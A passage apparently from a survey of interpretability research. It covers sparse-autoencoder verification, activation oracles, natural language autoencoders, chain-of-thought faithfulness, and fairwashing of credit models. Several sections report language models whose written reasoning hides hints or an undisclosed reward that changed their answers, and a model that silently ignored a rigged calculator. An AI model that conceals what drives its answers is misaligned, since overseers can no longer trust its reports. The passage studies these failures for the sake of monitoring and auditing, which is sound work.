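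The 21 per cent figure is a good reason not to treat every change of feature as an error, but it does not show how many of the changes are faithful. It is for predictions on reworded sentences, while the overlaps are for the worst points that a search found inside a box. A prediction can flip with little change in the activations if two words were almost equally likely, and the activations can change a great deal without changing the most likely word. The retrained SAE is also not close enough to show how many changes are faithful. With the default settings, its median proven gap was still 50.5, for boxes with a median radius of only 0.69.

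A more direct test would compare how far the model's activation moves with how much the features change. If the activation hardly moves but half the top features disappear, the replacement network is the likely cause. The losses near the cutoff in Huang and colleagues' SAEs look like this kind of error, but Huang and colleagues also warn that some rare features may correctly represent wording or syntax, and a paraphrase should switch those off. Adding context to a prompt gives the model something new to process, and *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that this changed the set of active features more than small local edits did.

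### Explanations that shorten a proof

Researchers can also use verification to grade an explanation of the model itself, without a replacement network. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each had one attention head and no MLPs. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, so a computer can try them all. This takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations and gives the exact accuracy, which was 99.92 per cent on average.

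A good explanation should make most of that work unnecessary. Gross and colleagues found that the attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it, then copies whatever it attends to most. A proof can use this to cover many inputs at once. If the model answers correctly even when the smaller numbers interfere as much as they can, the proof doesn't have to check every combination of them. The proof assumes the worst possible value for anything the explanation leaves out.

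One proof used only the facts that the model divides into separate pathways and that the order of the numbers hardly matters. It guaranteed an average accuracy of 95.3 per cent with about 2²⁵ operations, about four million times fewer than trying every input. Proofs that used more of the explanation needed only about 2²¹ operations, but the best of the main versions guaranteed just 70.2 per cent accuracy, and some guaranteed almost none.

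A wrong explanation weakens these guarantees but doesn't invalidate them, because the proof is valid for any set of weights. Gross and colleagues found some evidence that the strength of the guarantee reflects how faithful the explanation is. Some proofs assume that attention depends only on the size of each number, and among proofs of the same kind, the guarantee was stronger for models that came closer to meeting this assumption. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs partly because they assess accuracy and simplicity together and can be applied to explanations from other methods.

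An explanation's readability doesn't count in this method, which makes compact proofs an attractive check on plausible-sounding explanations. But the method needs a formal definition of good performance. Such a definition exists for a task like outputting the largest number, but one would have to be written for a safety property such as honesty before the method could be applied.

Scale is a more immediate obstacle. When Gross and colleagues approximated several of the model's matrices separately, the worst-case errors combined into a bound orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee trivial. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why small errors don't build up across a network's layers. They tested no model with more than one layer, and their proofs did not lead to any qualitatively new insight into the models.

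Ladner and Althoff's check works on much larger models because it handles one layer at a time. It takes a median of about 1.4 minutes per sentence and layer on a laptop. Linking the layers into a proof about a whole model is not yet possible. For example, the box at GPT-2's layer 6 is about five times too small. The largest replacement network they verified was an SAE with 131,072 features for Llama 3.2 1B. At layer 1, they could still bound its reconstruction error after major rewordings, but for 131,037 of the features they typically could not determine whether the SAE would select them.

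## Explanations that a language model writes itself

Investigators have to interpret heat maps, circuits and features, but they can ask a language model in English how it reached an answer. The reply is usually fluent and easy to follow, though that alone is little evidence that it is faithful.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, compared one such reply with a trace of the computation. They had Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, add 36 and 59. Asked how it got 95, the model gave the method taught in schools, which is to add the ones to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. The trace instead showed one path through the network estimating the sum roughly and another working out the last digit from the 6 and the 9. If the rough estimate narrows the answer to ten consecutive numbers, say 88 to 97, only one of them ends in 5, so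 the two paths together give 95 without carrying.

Nothing in training obviously forces a model's explanation of how it adds to match the computation it uses. The model learns how people describe addition from text they wrote, while training to predict the right digits rewards any computation that produces them. Its explanation is therefore much like the output of Jacovi and Goldberg's justification-writing component.

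The trace is also an explanation, and it has its own errors. It comes from a cross-layer transcoder, a kind of replacement network that can hide intermediate steps, such as carrying a 1. So the conflict between the trace and the model's account proves only that they can't both be complete. The trace is better supported, because it uses activations from the addition itself, whereas the model wrote its account afterwards.

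### Hints that go unmentioned

Models also write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text can affect the answer because it becomes part of the model's input as it continues writing. To test whether the reasoning leaves out influences on the answer, researchers add something to the prompt that may influence it and check whether the reasoning mentions the addition.

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. In one version of the test, the worked examples in the prompt were reordered so that the right answer was always option A. In another, the user suggested an answer. Both changes influenced the answers of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, and accuracy on a set of 13 reasoning tasks fell by as much as 36 percentage points. In their written reasoning,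 the models almost never mentioned the ordering or the suggestion, and instead gave other reasons for the biased answer.

Those models had no special training in reasoning. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested two models with such training. They asked each multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a user's opinion or an answer hidden in the prompt's metadata, and kept the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer and so had evidently used the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint in 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39 per cent.

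Reasoning models may still be an improvement. *Lie to Me* (2026), which reviews this research, describes a comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than similar models without reasoning training. However, the comparison used only one exam and one kind of hint, the user's opinion.

Newer models also fail to mention things that influence their answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in Claude Opus 4.6. When asked for a random odd number, the model always gave one. When the researchers added a line of code to its instructions that assigned a reward to even numbers, it nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. This is a toy case, and the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt. The researchers could not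 reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

How serious an omission is depends on what the written reasoning is meant to be. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. It uses hints such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". Suppose such a hint leads a model to look for reasons in favour of B, and those reasons then determine its answer. Written reasoning that gives only those reasons would be incomplete but accurate. A model can also mention a hint that had no effect on it, so finding the word "professor" in its reasoning does not show that the hint influenced the answer.

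That is a fair objection to treating every omission as a fabrication, but it helps an auditor less. Someone who read only the reasons for B would predict that the model would also answer B without the professor, and that prediction would be wrong in every case these tests count.

### Translating activations into prose

A model's own explanation may leave out what influenced its output. An alternative is to have a second model, called a verbaliser, read and describe the activations of the first, called the target. Two designs have received most of the attention.

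An activation oracle answers questions. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, run the target on some text, save its activations, and insert them into a prompt for the oracle, which is a further-trained copy of the target. The prompt contains placeholder tokens followed by a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" Early in the oracle's computation, each placeholder's activation *h* changes to

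h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

where *v* is the saved activation. The formula keeps the direction of *v* but scales it to the length of *h*, so activations from any layer arrive at a suitable size. The oracle learns from about a million examples with known answers. Some ask about the instructions the target was following, others ask yes-or-no questions about a text, and the rest require the oracle to predict the words just before or after the point where the activations came from.

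A natural language autoencoder (NLA) needs no questions or known answers. Its verbaliser turns an activation *h* into a few short paragraphs, *z*. A second network, the reconstructor, sees only the paragraphs and tries to recover the activation. Training makes the following error as small as possible, on average:

‖h − AR(z)‖²

where AR(*z*) is the reconstructor's output. The arrangement resembles an SAE, with English in place of the list of features. The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated captured 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the activations, which leaves room for the text to miss a good deal.

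The objective doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. When the researchers started training from plain copies of the target, the verbaliser produced nonsense, so they first trained it on summaries written by another model. That model, Claude Opus 4.5, was prompted to read snippets of text and describe what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at the end of each. The researchers acknowledge that this prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases. An NLA therefore first learns how to describe a model's thoughts from another model's guesses at what such thoughts would be.

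### Where the words come from

A verbaliser is itself a language model, so it has its own knowledge. If it correctly reports that the target associates Japan with the yen, that association might have come from the target's activations. But the verbaliser might equally have recovered only the word "Japan" from the activations and supplied the yen itself. The report reveals more about the target than the prompt does only if the association came from the activations.

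In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) gave an ordinary model a standard set of factual questions along with the original text but no activations. With Llama 3.1 8B, this baseline answered 64 per cent correctly on average, the same as a verbaliser trained to read activations. With Ministral 8B, the baseline scored 68 per cent and the verbaliser 61. They also trained a network to reconstruct the original text from the activations. Answers based on the reconstructed text were about as accurate as the trained verbaliser's for most types of question. Good scores on this test are therefore not evidence that a verbaliser reads anything beyond the prompt.

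The sources can be separated only if the target contains information that is in neither the prompt nor the verbaliser. Li and colleagues therefore trained target models on biographies of people who don't exist, then asked the verbaliser about those people. In one set, each person's tastes and country matched what the name suggested. In another, the researchers shuffled these attributes among the people, and in the last they made up both names and attributes. The table compares the accuracy of the trained verbaliser on Llama with that of a model given only the text.

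| Biographies | Country: verbaliser | Country: text only | Board game: verbaliser | Board game: text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes fit the name | 72% | 36% | 42% | 11% |
| Attributes shuffled | 3% | 2% | 1% | 0% |
| Everything made up | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The verbaliser did well only when the answer could be guessed from the name. When it read activations from the target model trained on shuffled facts, its answers matched the original, stereotyped facts better than the shuffled ones the target had learned.

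The reverse test gave a similar result. The researchers taught the made-up facts to the verbaliser but not to the target, so correct answers could not have come from the target, and a faithful verbaliser should have scored zero. The verbaliser scored between 12 and 45 per cent, depending on the attribute. Some of its correct answers were probably lucky guesses, since it had learned the possible values for each attribute and there were at most ten.

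Broader training seems to help. Karvonen and colleagues built their own version of the shuffled test, in which they gave the target only a sentence like "My name is Maria Silva" and asked their oracles about the person. Oracles for open models were right about 14 per cent of the time, compared with about 5 per cent for a verbaliser with no training. An oracle for Claude 3.5 Haiku reached 35 per cent. When asked directly, the open models could answer over 80 per cent of such questions, so their oracles recovered only a small part of the information those models could provide.

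The same researchers tested the oracle on models trained to play a guessing game, in which the model gives clues to a secret word but must never say it. The word appeared nowhere in the prompts, and the oracle had not been trained on activations from a model with a secret. It named the word in 21 per cent of cases, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier interpretability method. This is good evidence that some information comes from the activations, but an auditor with no answer key would get nearly four wrong words for every right one. Karvonen and colleagues say that the oracle often guesses wrongly and tends to answer even when it has little evidence, because it was not trained to express doubt.

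Later tests on less artificial tasks were discouraging. In *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, an oracle could not identify what was confusing a model that had received a logic puzzle with a key fact missing. It was better at explaining why a model had abandoned a line of reasoning, but a follow-up experiment suggested that its correct answers mostly repeated words from nearby text. It drew mainly on knowledge it already had when asked about topics that Chinese models censor. A related post, *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, adds that the oracle answered these questions more readily when given no activations. The oracles showed some ability on tasks closer to their training, such as noticing that someone had altered the target model's activations before the change became visible in its text. According to both accounts, better training should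 fix much of this. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried four improvements, which made the oracles more pleasant to use but only marginally more capable.

### A reader that learns not to read

A verbaliser can also fail to report something that is there. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, used the secret-word game with a different model, Qwen3-8B. Their standard oracle, trained on the original Qwen, named the secret word in 93 per cent of cases when it read activations from a model giving a clue. That figure overstates the oracle's ability, because it could work out the word from the clue, as a player would. The oracle still did well when the model's text was uninformative, at least for models that had learned to play the game helpfully. Models that had learned to refuse questions about the secret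 were harder to read.

An oracle trained on the suspect model's own activations did much worse than the standard oracle, although an auditor might expect it to do better. For helpful models trained only on the game, the standard oracle named the word 94 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for oracles trained on a model with a different secret and 35 per cent for oracles trained on a model with the same secret.

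A probe could still find the secret word in the specialised oracle's own activations, and Bersia and Gaintseva located the failure in the later steps that turn those activations into an answer. The oracle may have failed because the secret was present in every training example, so it never helped to distinguish one right answer from another. If so, such an oracle would be especially likely to miss a goal that affects everything a model does. The effect was smaller for models that refused questions about their secrets, and all the oracles did worse on those models.

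### Text that identifies without describing

The training objective of NLAs creates a version of this problem. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a text can contain enough information to identify an activation while describing it wrongly. Suppose that every activation comes from a text about either law or medicine. The verbaliser writes "this is about sailing" for law and "this is about cookery" for medicine, and the reconstructor learns which topic each phrase stands for. It can then reconstruct the activations as well as it could from the correct topic names, even though every description is false.

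Real NLAs are not that bad, but high scores don't rule the problem out. Slava Chalnev, who developed a similar method independently, found that his verbaliser's text was enough to pick the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), he took this mostly as confirmation that the cycle worked, "not that the descriptions are good". Simple probes classified the same activations more accurately.

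Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the text, shuffling its points and translating it into French before passing it to the reconstructor. The reconstructions got only slightly worse. This is good evidence against a code in the choice or order of words, but no evidence against the sailing and cookery code, which would work equally well in French.

To test truth more directly, they had a language model extract the claims that an NLA made about a text and check them against it. A substantial share were false, and that share stayed roughly flat during training. For an article about Korean historical records, the NLA correctly identified the subject but also named a chronicle that the article didn't mention. Claims about the general theme were more often right than claims about names or quotations, and a claim that recurred at several neighbouring words was more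 likely to be true. Deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, which suggests that true content carries more of the information. But false claims on a related subject helped more than unrelated ones, so an inaccurate description can still help the reconstruction. The researchers advise reading NLA text for recurring themes and treating each specific statement with suspicion.

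All of these checks test claims about the input, which anyone can look up. NLAs are attractive for their claims about what the model was planning or suspecting, but there is no record to check those against. Nobody knows whether they are false more or less often than claims about the input.

Researchers have had some success in reducing invented content. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, added a reward for true claims about the text and a penalty for false ones during a short final phase of training, and accuracy improved substantially. When they used the reward and penalty throughout training, the explanations became vague and full of hedges. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, changed the training objective so that an explanation has to describe the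 whole range of activations compatible with it, not just one. In three families of open models, this curbed the growth in invented content that ordinary training produced.

More training on reconstruction doesn't always make the explanations more useful. In Bazzani and Mossing's experiments, every measure of usefulness improved over the first 100 rounds. After that, the reconstructions kept improving, but the text became less likely to mention a sensible method for a maths problem or to reveal the period of a book.

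The same study contains the best evidence that NLAs add something to the prompt. The researchers asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, the period of a book, or the native language of someone writing in English. They phrased each question in 32 ways and gave Qwen either the document or NLA text from a few random points in it. With almost every phrasing, Qwen was more accurate with the NLA text, which reverses the result of Li and colleagues' text-only control. However, a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, did much better from the document alone than Qwen did with either text, so the information was not exclusive to the activations. An NLA seems able to bring out what Qwen picks up from a document but can't report when asked.

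### Contents and causes

Like a probe's result, even an accurate written list of what a model represents does not show which items affected its behaviour. An investigator has to intervene to find out. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested this with claims that some feature of a prompt drives a model's behaviour. For each claim, the researchers edited the feature and observed whether the behaviour changed. A predictor had to forecast the result from the transcript alone or from the transcript and the output of an activation-reading tool.

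None of the three tools tested, including an NLA, helped the predictor do better than it did with the transcript alone for either of the two main target models. An overnight search by Claude Fable 5 for better prompts and settings did not change this. The tools usually mentioned both the feature and the behaviour. But among the claims whose edit changed the behaviour, the NLA text contained an explicit statement that one caused the other in only 0.6 per cent of cases, so the predictor had to guess at causes based on which concepts appeared near each other.

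Bazzani and Mossing reached a similar conclusion using hints. They gave Qwen 30 questions with a black square beside each right answer, then one with the square beside a wrong answer. When Qwen got that last question wrong, they removed the square to test whether it had caused the error, and asked a judge to infer the same from the NLA text. The judge's performance stopped improving early in the NLA's training, and none of their changes to the method raised it much. They suggest that a single activation may hold little information about what the model would have done otherwise, in which case translating the activation better would not provide that information.

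### What the text is still good for

The strongest argument for trusting written reasoning applies to hard problems. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so when a calculation needs more successive steps than the layers can perform, the model has to write out intermediate results and use them in later steps. The text is then part of the computation, and an auditor who reads it sees some of the actual working. A model can add 36 and 59 without writing anything down, so its account of how it did the sum need not match what it computed.

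Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. *Lie to Me* describes an early study of Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or reworded it, then checked whether the answer changed. The answer may not depend on the reasoning even when a model writes its working out in full. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a problem on which Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly calculated 24 in writing but gave 48 as its answer.

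Reasoning can also be useful when it is incomplete. If a model writes down a plan to cheat, an auditor can act on it even if the model leaves out other things. The absence of such a plan is much weaker evidence that the model isn't cheating, since the hint tests show that influences often go unmentioned. *Lie to Me* similarly distinguishes faithfulness from monitorability, noting that reasoning can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor because it omits a key factor.

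At best, translated activations suggest hypotheses that other methods can test. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. NLA text repeatedly referred to Russian well before the reply began, and in one example it did so before the word "vodka", the only apparent cue in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that someone had translated prompts in the training data into English but left the answers in the original language. They searched for such examples and found them. This finding doesn't depend on whether the NLA was faithful, because people can read the faulty examples directly.

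Another of their cases shows a limit of this kind of support. The researchers gave the same model a sum whose answer was 491, along with a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. NLA text suggested that the model had already worked out the answer, and a circuit trace supported this, with features for numbers ending in 91 active before the calculator ran. The NLA text also referred to deception, but only at the point where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had registered the mismatch and had not planned to deceive anyone. The trace supports their account of the arithmetic but not their claim about intention, for which the NLA text is the only evidence they report.

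## Explanations that hide what a classifier uses

The researchers in those experiments wanted to find out what a model was doing. A lender that has to show a regulator that its credit model ignores race may already know that the model uses race, and may prefer to hide it. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, call such a situation adversarial, because the parties giving and receiving the explanation have opposing interests. When engineers debug their own model, by contrast, everyone involved gains from an accurate explanation.

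Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, define fairwashing as "promoting the false perception that a machine learning model respects some ethical values". In an example from *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023), a bank favours one demographic group for loans without good reason and hides this by choosing a different explanation for its decisions. The people it turns down then have no grounds to contest the decision. Training can also produce misleadingly tidy explanations unintentionally, but a fairwashing lender has a motive to pick the explanation that suits it.

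### Two lenders with the same decisions

Suppose two lenders use credit models that receive the same two inputs about each applicant, both either 0 or 1. The first, x₁, records race, and the second, x₂, records which of two districts the applicant lives in. The town is so segregated that x₁ equals x₂ for every applicant on record. Lender A's model outputs x₁ and lender B's outputs x₂, where 1 means approval.

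The two models make the same decision about every applicant, but lender A uses only race and lender B uses only the district, so the correct explanations are opposite. Any weighted average of the two inputs would also give the same decisions. If lender A claims to use only the district, every decision on file will fit the claim. The XOR networks had the same identifiability problem, but nobody stood to gain from claiming one circuit rather than another.

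In practice, inputs are seldom exactly equal and models seldom agree completely. On a diabetes dataset, Bordt and colleagues compared a linear model with a random forest, which combines many decision trees. The models agreed on 94 per cent of predictions, but even when they agreed about a person, their explanations could differ considerably. For each applicant in a standard credit dataset, the researchers found more than 100 different explanations of the form "you would have got the loan if your income had been higher", so a lender could choose among them without saying anything false.

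The same ambiguity can make a model look worse than it is. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, discusses COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a simpler model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a model that uses race can imitate one that doesn't. In her view, the imitation could not show whether COMPAS uses race.

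### Sharing out a prediction

A common way to calculate attributions uses the Shapley value from game theory, which divides a team's winnings among its players. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (Galinkin, 2022) describes how SHAP, a popular method, applies this to predictions by treating the inputs as players. In principle, SHAP reveals an applicant's inputs one at a time, records how much each changes the expected output, and averages these changes over every possible order.

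Let *v(S)* be the model's average output when the inputs in the set *S* have the applicant's values and the others come from a reference population. With two inputs, the attribution for the first is

φ₁ = ½[v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½[v({1,2}) − v({2})]

The left bracket is the effect of revealing x₁ first, and the right bracket is the effect of revealing it after x₂.

Take an applicant for whom both inputs are 1, and a reference population in which half the people have two 1s and the other half have two 0s. For lender A, *v(∅)* is 0.5, *v({1})* is 1, *v({2})* is 0.5 and *v({1,2})* is 1. Race therefore gets ½(0.5) + ½(0.5) = 0.5, and the district gets 0. For lender B, the district gets 0.5 and race gets 0.

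These attributions are correct, and they distinguish two models that look the same in the records. This is possible because the 0.5 for *v({2})* includes the model's output for someone who lives in district 1 and whose race is coded 0, and no such person is on record. Another version of the method fills in the missing input only from people who share the value of the known input. Every combination is then realistic, but *v({2})* rises to 1 for lender A, and race and district get 0.25 each for both lenders, so half the credit for lender A's decision goes to an input that its model ignores.

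*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that individual attributions fail even for simple functions with a single group of correlated inputs, and proposes scoring groups of inputs instead. A joint score of 0.5 for race and district would be accurate for both lenders but would not answer the regulator's question.

### When an attribution is no better than a guess

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a more general limit. It applies to any attribution method with two properties:

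- The method is *complete* if the attributions add up to the model's output for this applicant minus its average output over a baseline, such as the reference population.
- It is *linear* if, whenever a model just adds together a separate function of each input, each input gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both. People often choose them for that reason.

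The theorem concerns the effect of a small change in one input, such as whether a slightly higher income would raise an applicant's score. It assumes that the input can vary continuously around the applicant's value and that some of the baseline lies outside that neighbourhood. It also assumes that the range of possible models is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near the applicant with simple, piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

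Suppose someone has to decide from the attribution alone whether the score rises or falls with income near the applicant. Let the test's specificity be its lowest probability of a correct answer across all models where the score rises, and its sensitivity the lowest probability across all models where it falls. For any such test,

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, and always answering "rises" gives 1 and 0, so both strategies total 1. No method of reading the attribution can guarantee a better combination.

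To see why, suppose a model's only input is income. Completeness requires income's attribution to equal the applicant's score minus the average score. If two models both give 0.6 to someone earning £40,000 and both average 0.5 over the population, income gets 0.1 in each. But one model's score may rise with income around £40,000 while the other's falls, as long as the scores at other incomes keep both averages at 0.5. Linearity extends this argument to models with many inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any behaviour near the applicant and any attribution, including zero, some model has both.

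So a positive attribution for income doesn't mean that earning more would help, and a zero attribution for age doesn't mean that the model ignores age. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that treated near-zero Shapley values as a sign that an eligibility rule didn't affect the survival results. Given the theorem, that inference may be no better than guessing.

The proof by Bilodeau and colleagues does not cover everything a regulator might ask. They say it extends to discrete inputs with more than a few values, which leaves out a race variable coded 0 or 1. If the model is linear, attributions recover its behaviour exactly. For very small changes to an input, the plain gradient gives the right answer where SHAP and integrated gradients may not.

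The theorem is also about the worst case, and ordinary training might never produce the models on which attributions fail. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five sets of tabular records, including credit approvals, and three sets of images. They trained ten networks on each set and compared the attributions with the effects of changing the inputs. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test. Gradients and other methods that use only inputs near the example did much better on some of the tabular data, but no method did well on images. The networks were small, but nobody had designed them to mislead.

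### The highest point of a function

*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) proves a similar result for feature visualisation, which synthesises an image that activates a chosen unit as strongly as possible. The image is supposed to show what the unit detects, and some researchers have proposed using such images in audits. The paper examines how well an auditor can predict the unit's response to a new image when given ideal visualisations, meaning the exact inputs that produce the unit's highest and lowest outputs, along with those outputs.

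No rule for predicting a unit's output from its visualisations can guarantee an error of less than half the unit's range for every unit with those same visualisations. An auditor could guarantee an error no larger than that without looking at the visualisations, by always predicting the midpoint of the range. For example, suppose a unit's output rises from 0 to 1 as its only input goes from 0 to 1. At an input of 0.5, the output could be 0.01 or 0.99, so the auditor can't tell which extreme it is closer to.

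The result holds for neural networks in general and for trained ones. Geirhos and colleagues found that prediction becomes possible only with strong prior knowledge, such as knowing that the function is a straight line in one input. Like the attribution theorem, this result concerns guarantees, and visualisations might still be informative about the units that training tends to produce. However, in the first two-thirds of an ordinary image classifier's layers, the activations for a visualisation of a class resembled those for real photographs of that class about as little as they resembled those for photographs of other things. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to explore a network, not to confirm claims about it. They do not consider visualisations reliable for an outside auditor who did not train the model.

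### Neutral plots and real customers

Since 2020, several groups have shown that discriminatory classifiers can appear neutral under standard explanation tools. One example is *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2024). In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) expect fairwashing to be difficult to detect in practice.

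Xin and colleagues studied partial dependence plots, which show how a model's average prediction changes with one input, such as a driver's age. In its guidance, the association of US state insurance regulators expects insurers that use certain kinds of complex model to submit interpretability plots for each input, so officials rely on such plots. Xin and colleagues advise against treating partial dependence plots as evidence that a model is fair. Their result assumes that the regulator cannot inspect the code.

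In a 2026 article for the Wharton School, Huang and Hooker warn that a board that approves a model because its plots look neutral has not approved the decisions the model will make about customers. A thick file of plots offers little protection if those decisions prove biased. Huang and Hooker recommend examining the model's outputs for real groups of customers, such as age bands or locations, and comparing several explanation methods with individual cases. They also want companies to employ people who know what each tool measures and can challenge it. In *Why AI interpretations might be lying to you*, a column for actuaries, Huang adds that a company should decide what an explanation is for before it builds the model.

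### Checking the model without the lender's explanation

Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner who can query a model should ignore the lender's explanations. Checking whether an explanation matches the model requires queries, and the examiner could use those queries to look for discrimination directly, for example by comparing approval rates between groups.

Direct queries can also answer the questions that defeat attributions. Bilodeau and colleagues give a simple test of whether a model responds to an input at all: try *n* random values near the applicant's own and see whether the output changes. If the model does respond, the test detects it with a probability of at least

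1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

where δ is the width of the range tested, ε is the smallest change in output that matters, and *L* is a limit on how steeply the output can change. With δ = 0.05, ε = 0.01 and *L* = 1, five queries give a probability of about 92 per cent. The cost grows exponentially with the number of inputs that vary together. For ten inputs, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that a probability above 90 per cent takes roughly 20,000 queries.

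Tests of outcomes measure a model's effects, but a rule may concern its inputs. Lenders A and B approve exactly the same people, so comparing approval rates can't show which of them uses race. A query about an imaginary applicant whose race and district don't match would show it. According to Xin and colleagues, California requires three mandatory factors to count for more in car insurance prices than any optional ones, and a regulator can't check that from prices alone.

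The lender may also control the answers an auditor receives. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) notes that a company can answer an auditor's queries differently from ordinary customers' queries, or supply a biased sample of its decisions. Auditors can check the answers against what they already know or against an independent source, if they have one.

Access to the weights, code and training data removes much of this difficulty. An examiner can run the model privately, check that the explanation software works and retrain the model, though few examiners have the time or money to retrain many models. For lenders A and B, looking at the weights would be enough. For a large network, full access still doesn't reveal which of several reasonable explanations is right. Bordt and colleagues add that the examiner would struggle to show that a lender's choice of architecture or training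 data was improper, even though those choices affect the explanations.

An independent party could calculate the explanations and choose the method, settings and reference population, which would stop the lender from picking the most flattering result. The result could still be wrong, because the theorem on attributions applies whoever does the calculation, and a model altered to look neutral may look neutral to an honest auditor too. Auditors can also collude with the company, which is the main concern of *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*. The paper proposes checking each auditor's new reports against that auditor's own history.

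### Models simple enough to read

Rudin would avoid the problem by not using opaque models for decisions that seriously affect people's lives. She argues that if an explanation matched a model perfectly, nobody would need the original model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong about a tenth of cases, and the reader doesn't know which. If a short list of rules makes the decisions instead, the rules are also the explanation, so the two can't disagree.

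Rudin disputes the usual objection that simple models are less accurate. She argues that for tabular data with meaningful inputs, there is often no significant difference in accuracy between simple and complex models. Her main example is a model with three rules, based only on age and the number of past crimes, which predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person, and if clerks mistype 1 per cent of them, more than half of the forms will contain an error. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms she compared differed in performance by at most 1 per cent. Being able to read the models helped her team find and correct problems in the data.

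*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes Rudin's proposed rule that no opaque model should be used for a high-stakes decision unless the deployer can prove that no interpretable model is similarly accurate. This puts the burden of proof on the lender, which has the data and the expertise. The rule also conflicts with the lender's interests. Rudin notes that companies profit from keeping their models secret and could hardly charge for a model made up of three public rules.

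The argument is strongest for loans, bail and insurance, where the inputs are things like income and age. Rudin accepts that deep learning has major advantages when the inputs are pixels, and that interpretability is much harder to define in that case, though she thinks designers can build in some interpretability without losing accuracy. Bordt and colleagues expect simple models to be harder to manipulate, but in 2022 they knew of no research that had tested such models in an adversarial setting.

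A readable model can also be unfair. Lender B's model is a single rule, and anyone can see that it uses only the district, but it approves and rejects exactly the same people as lender A's model.

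## Models trained to look interpretable

Rudin proposed avoiding misleading explanations by using models simple enough to read. A short list of rules rarely works for photographs or language, so some designers instead train a neural network to have readable parts. They usually want the truth, unlike a lender who picks a flattering explanation. But once training rewards a network for looking interpretable, its appearance is weaker evidence of how it works.

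### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that statistical regularities tend to break down when policymakers use them for control. People usually state Goodhart's law more generally, as the claim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Suppose designers rate networks with a score S = F + A, where F is how faithful the explanations are and A is everything else that raises the score, such as tidy-looking units. If A varies little among ordinary networks, ranking them by S is nearly the same as ranking them by F. But training on S rewards a point of A as much as a point of F, so it will tend to increase whichever is easier to increase. In a hypothetical case, a network might go from F = 6 and A = 1 to F = 5 and A = 5. Its score would rise from 7 to 10 while its explanations became less faithful. Choosing the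 highest-scoring of many networks has a similar but usually weaker effect, because that network is likely to have an unusually high A.

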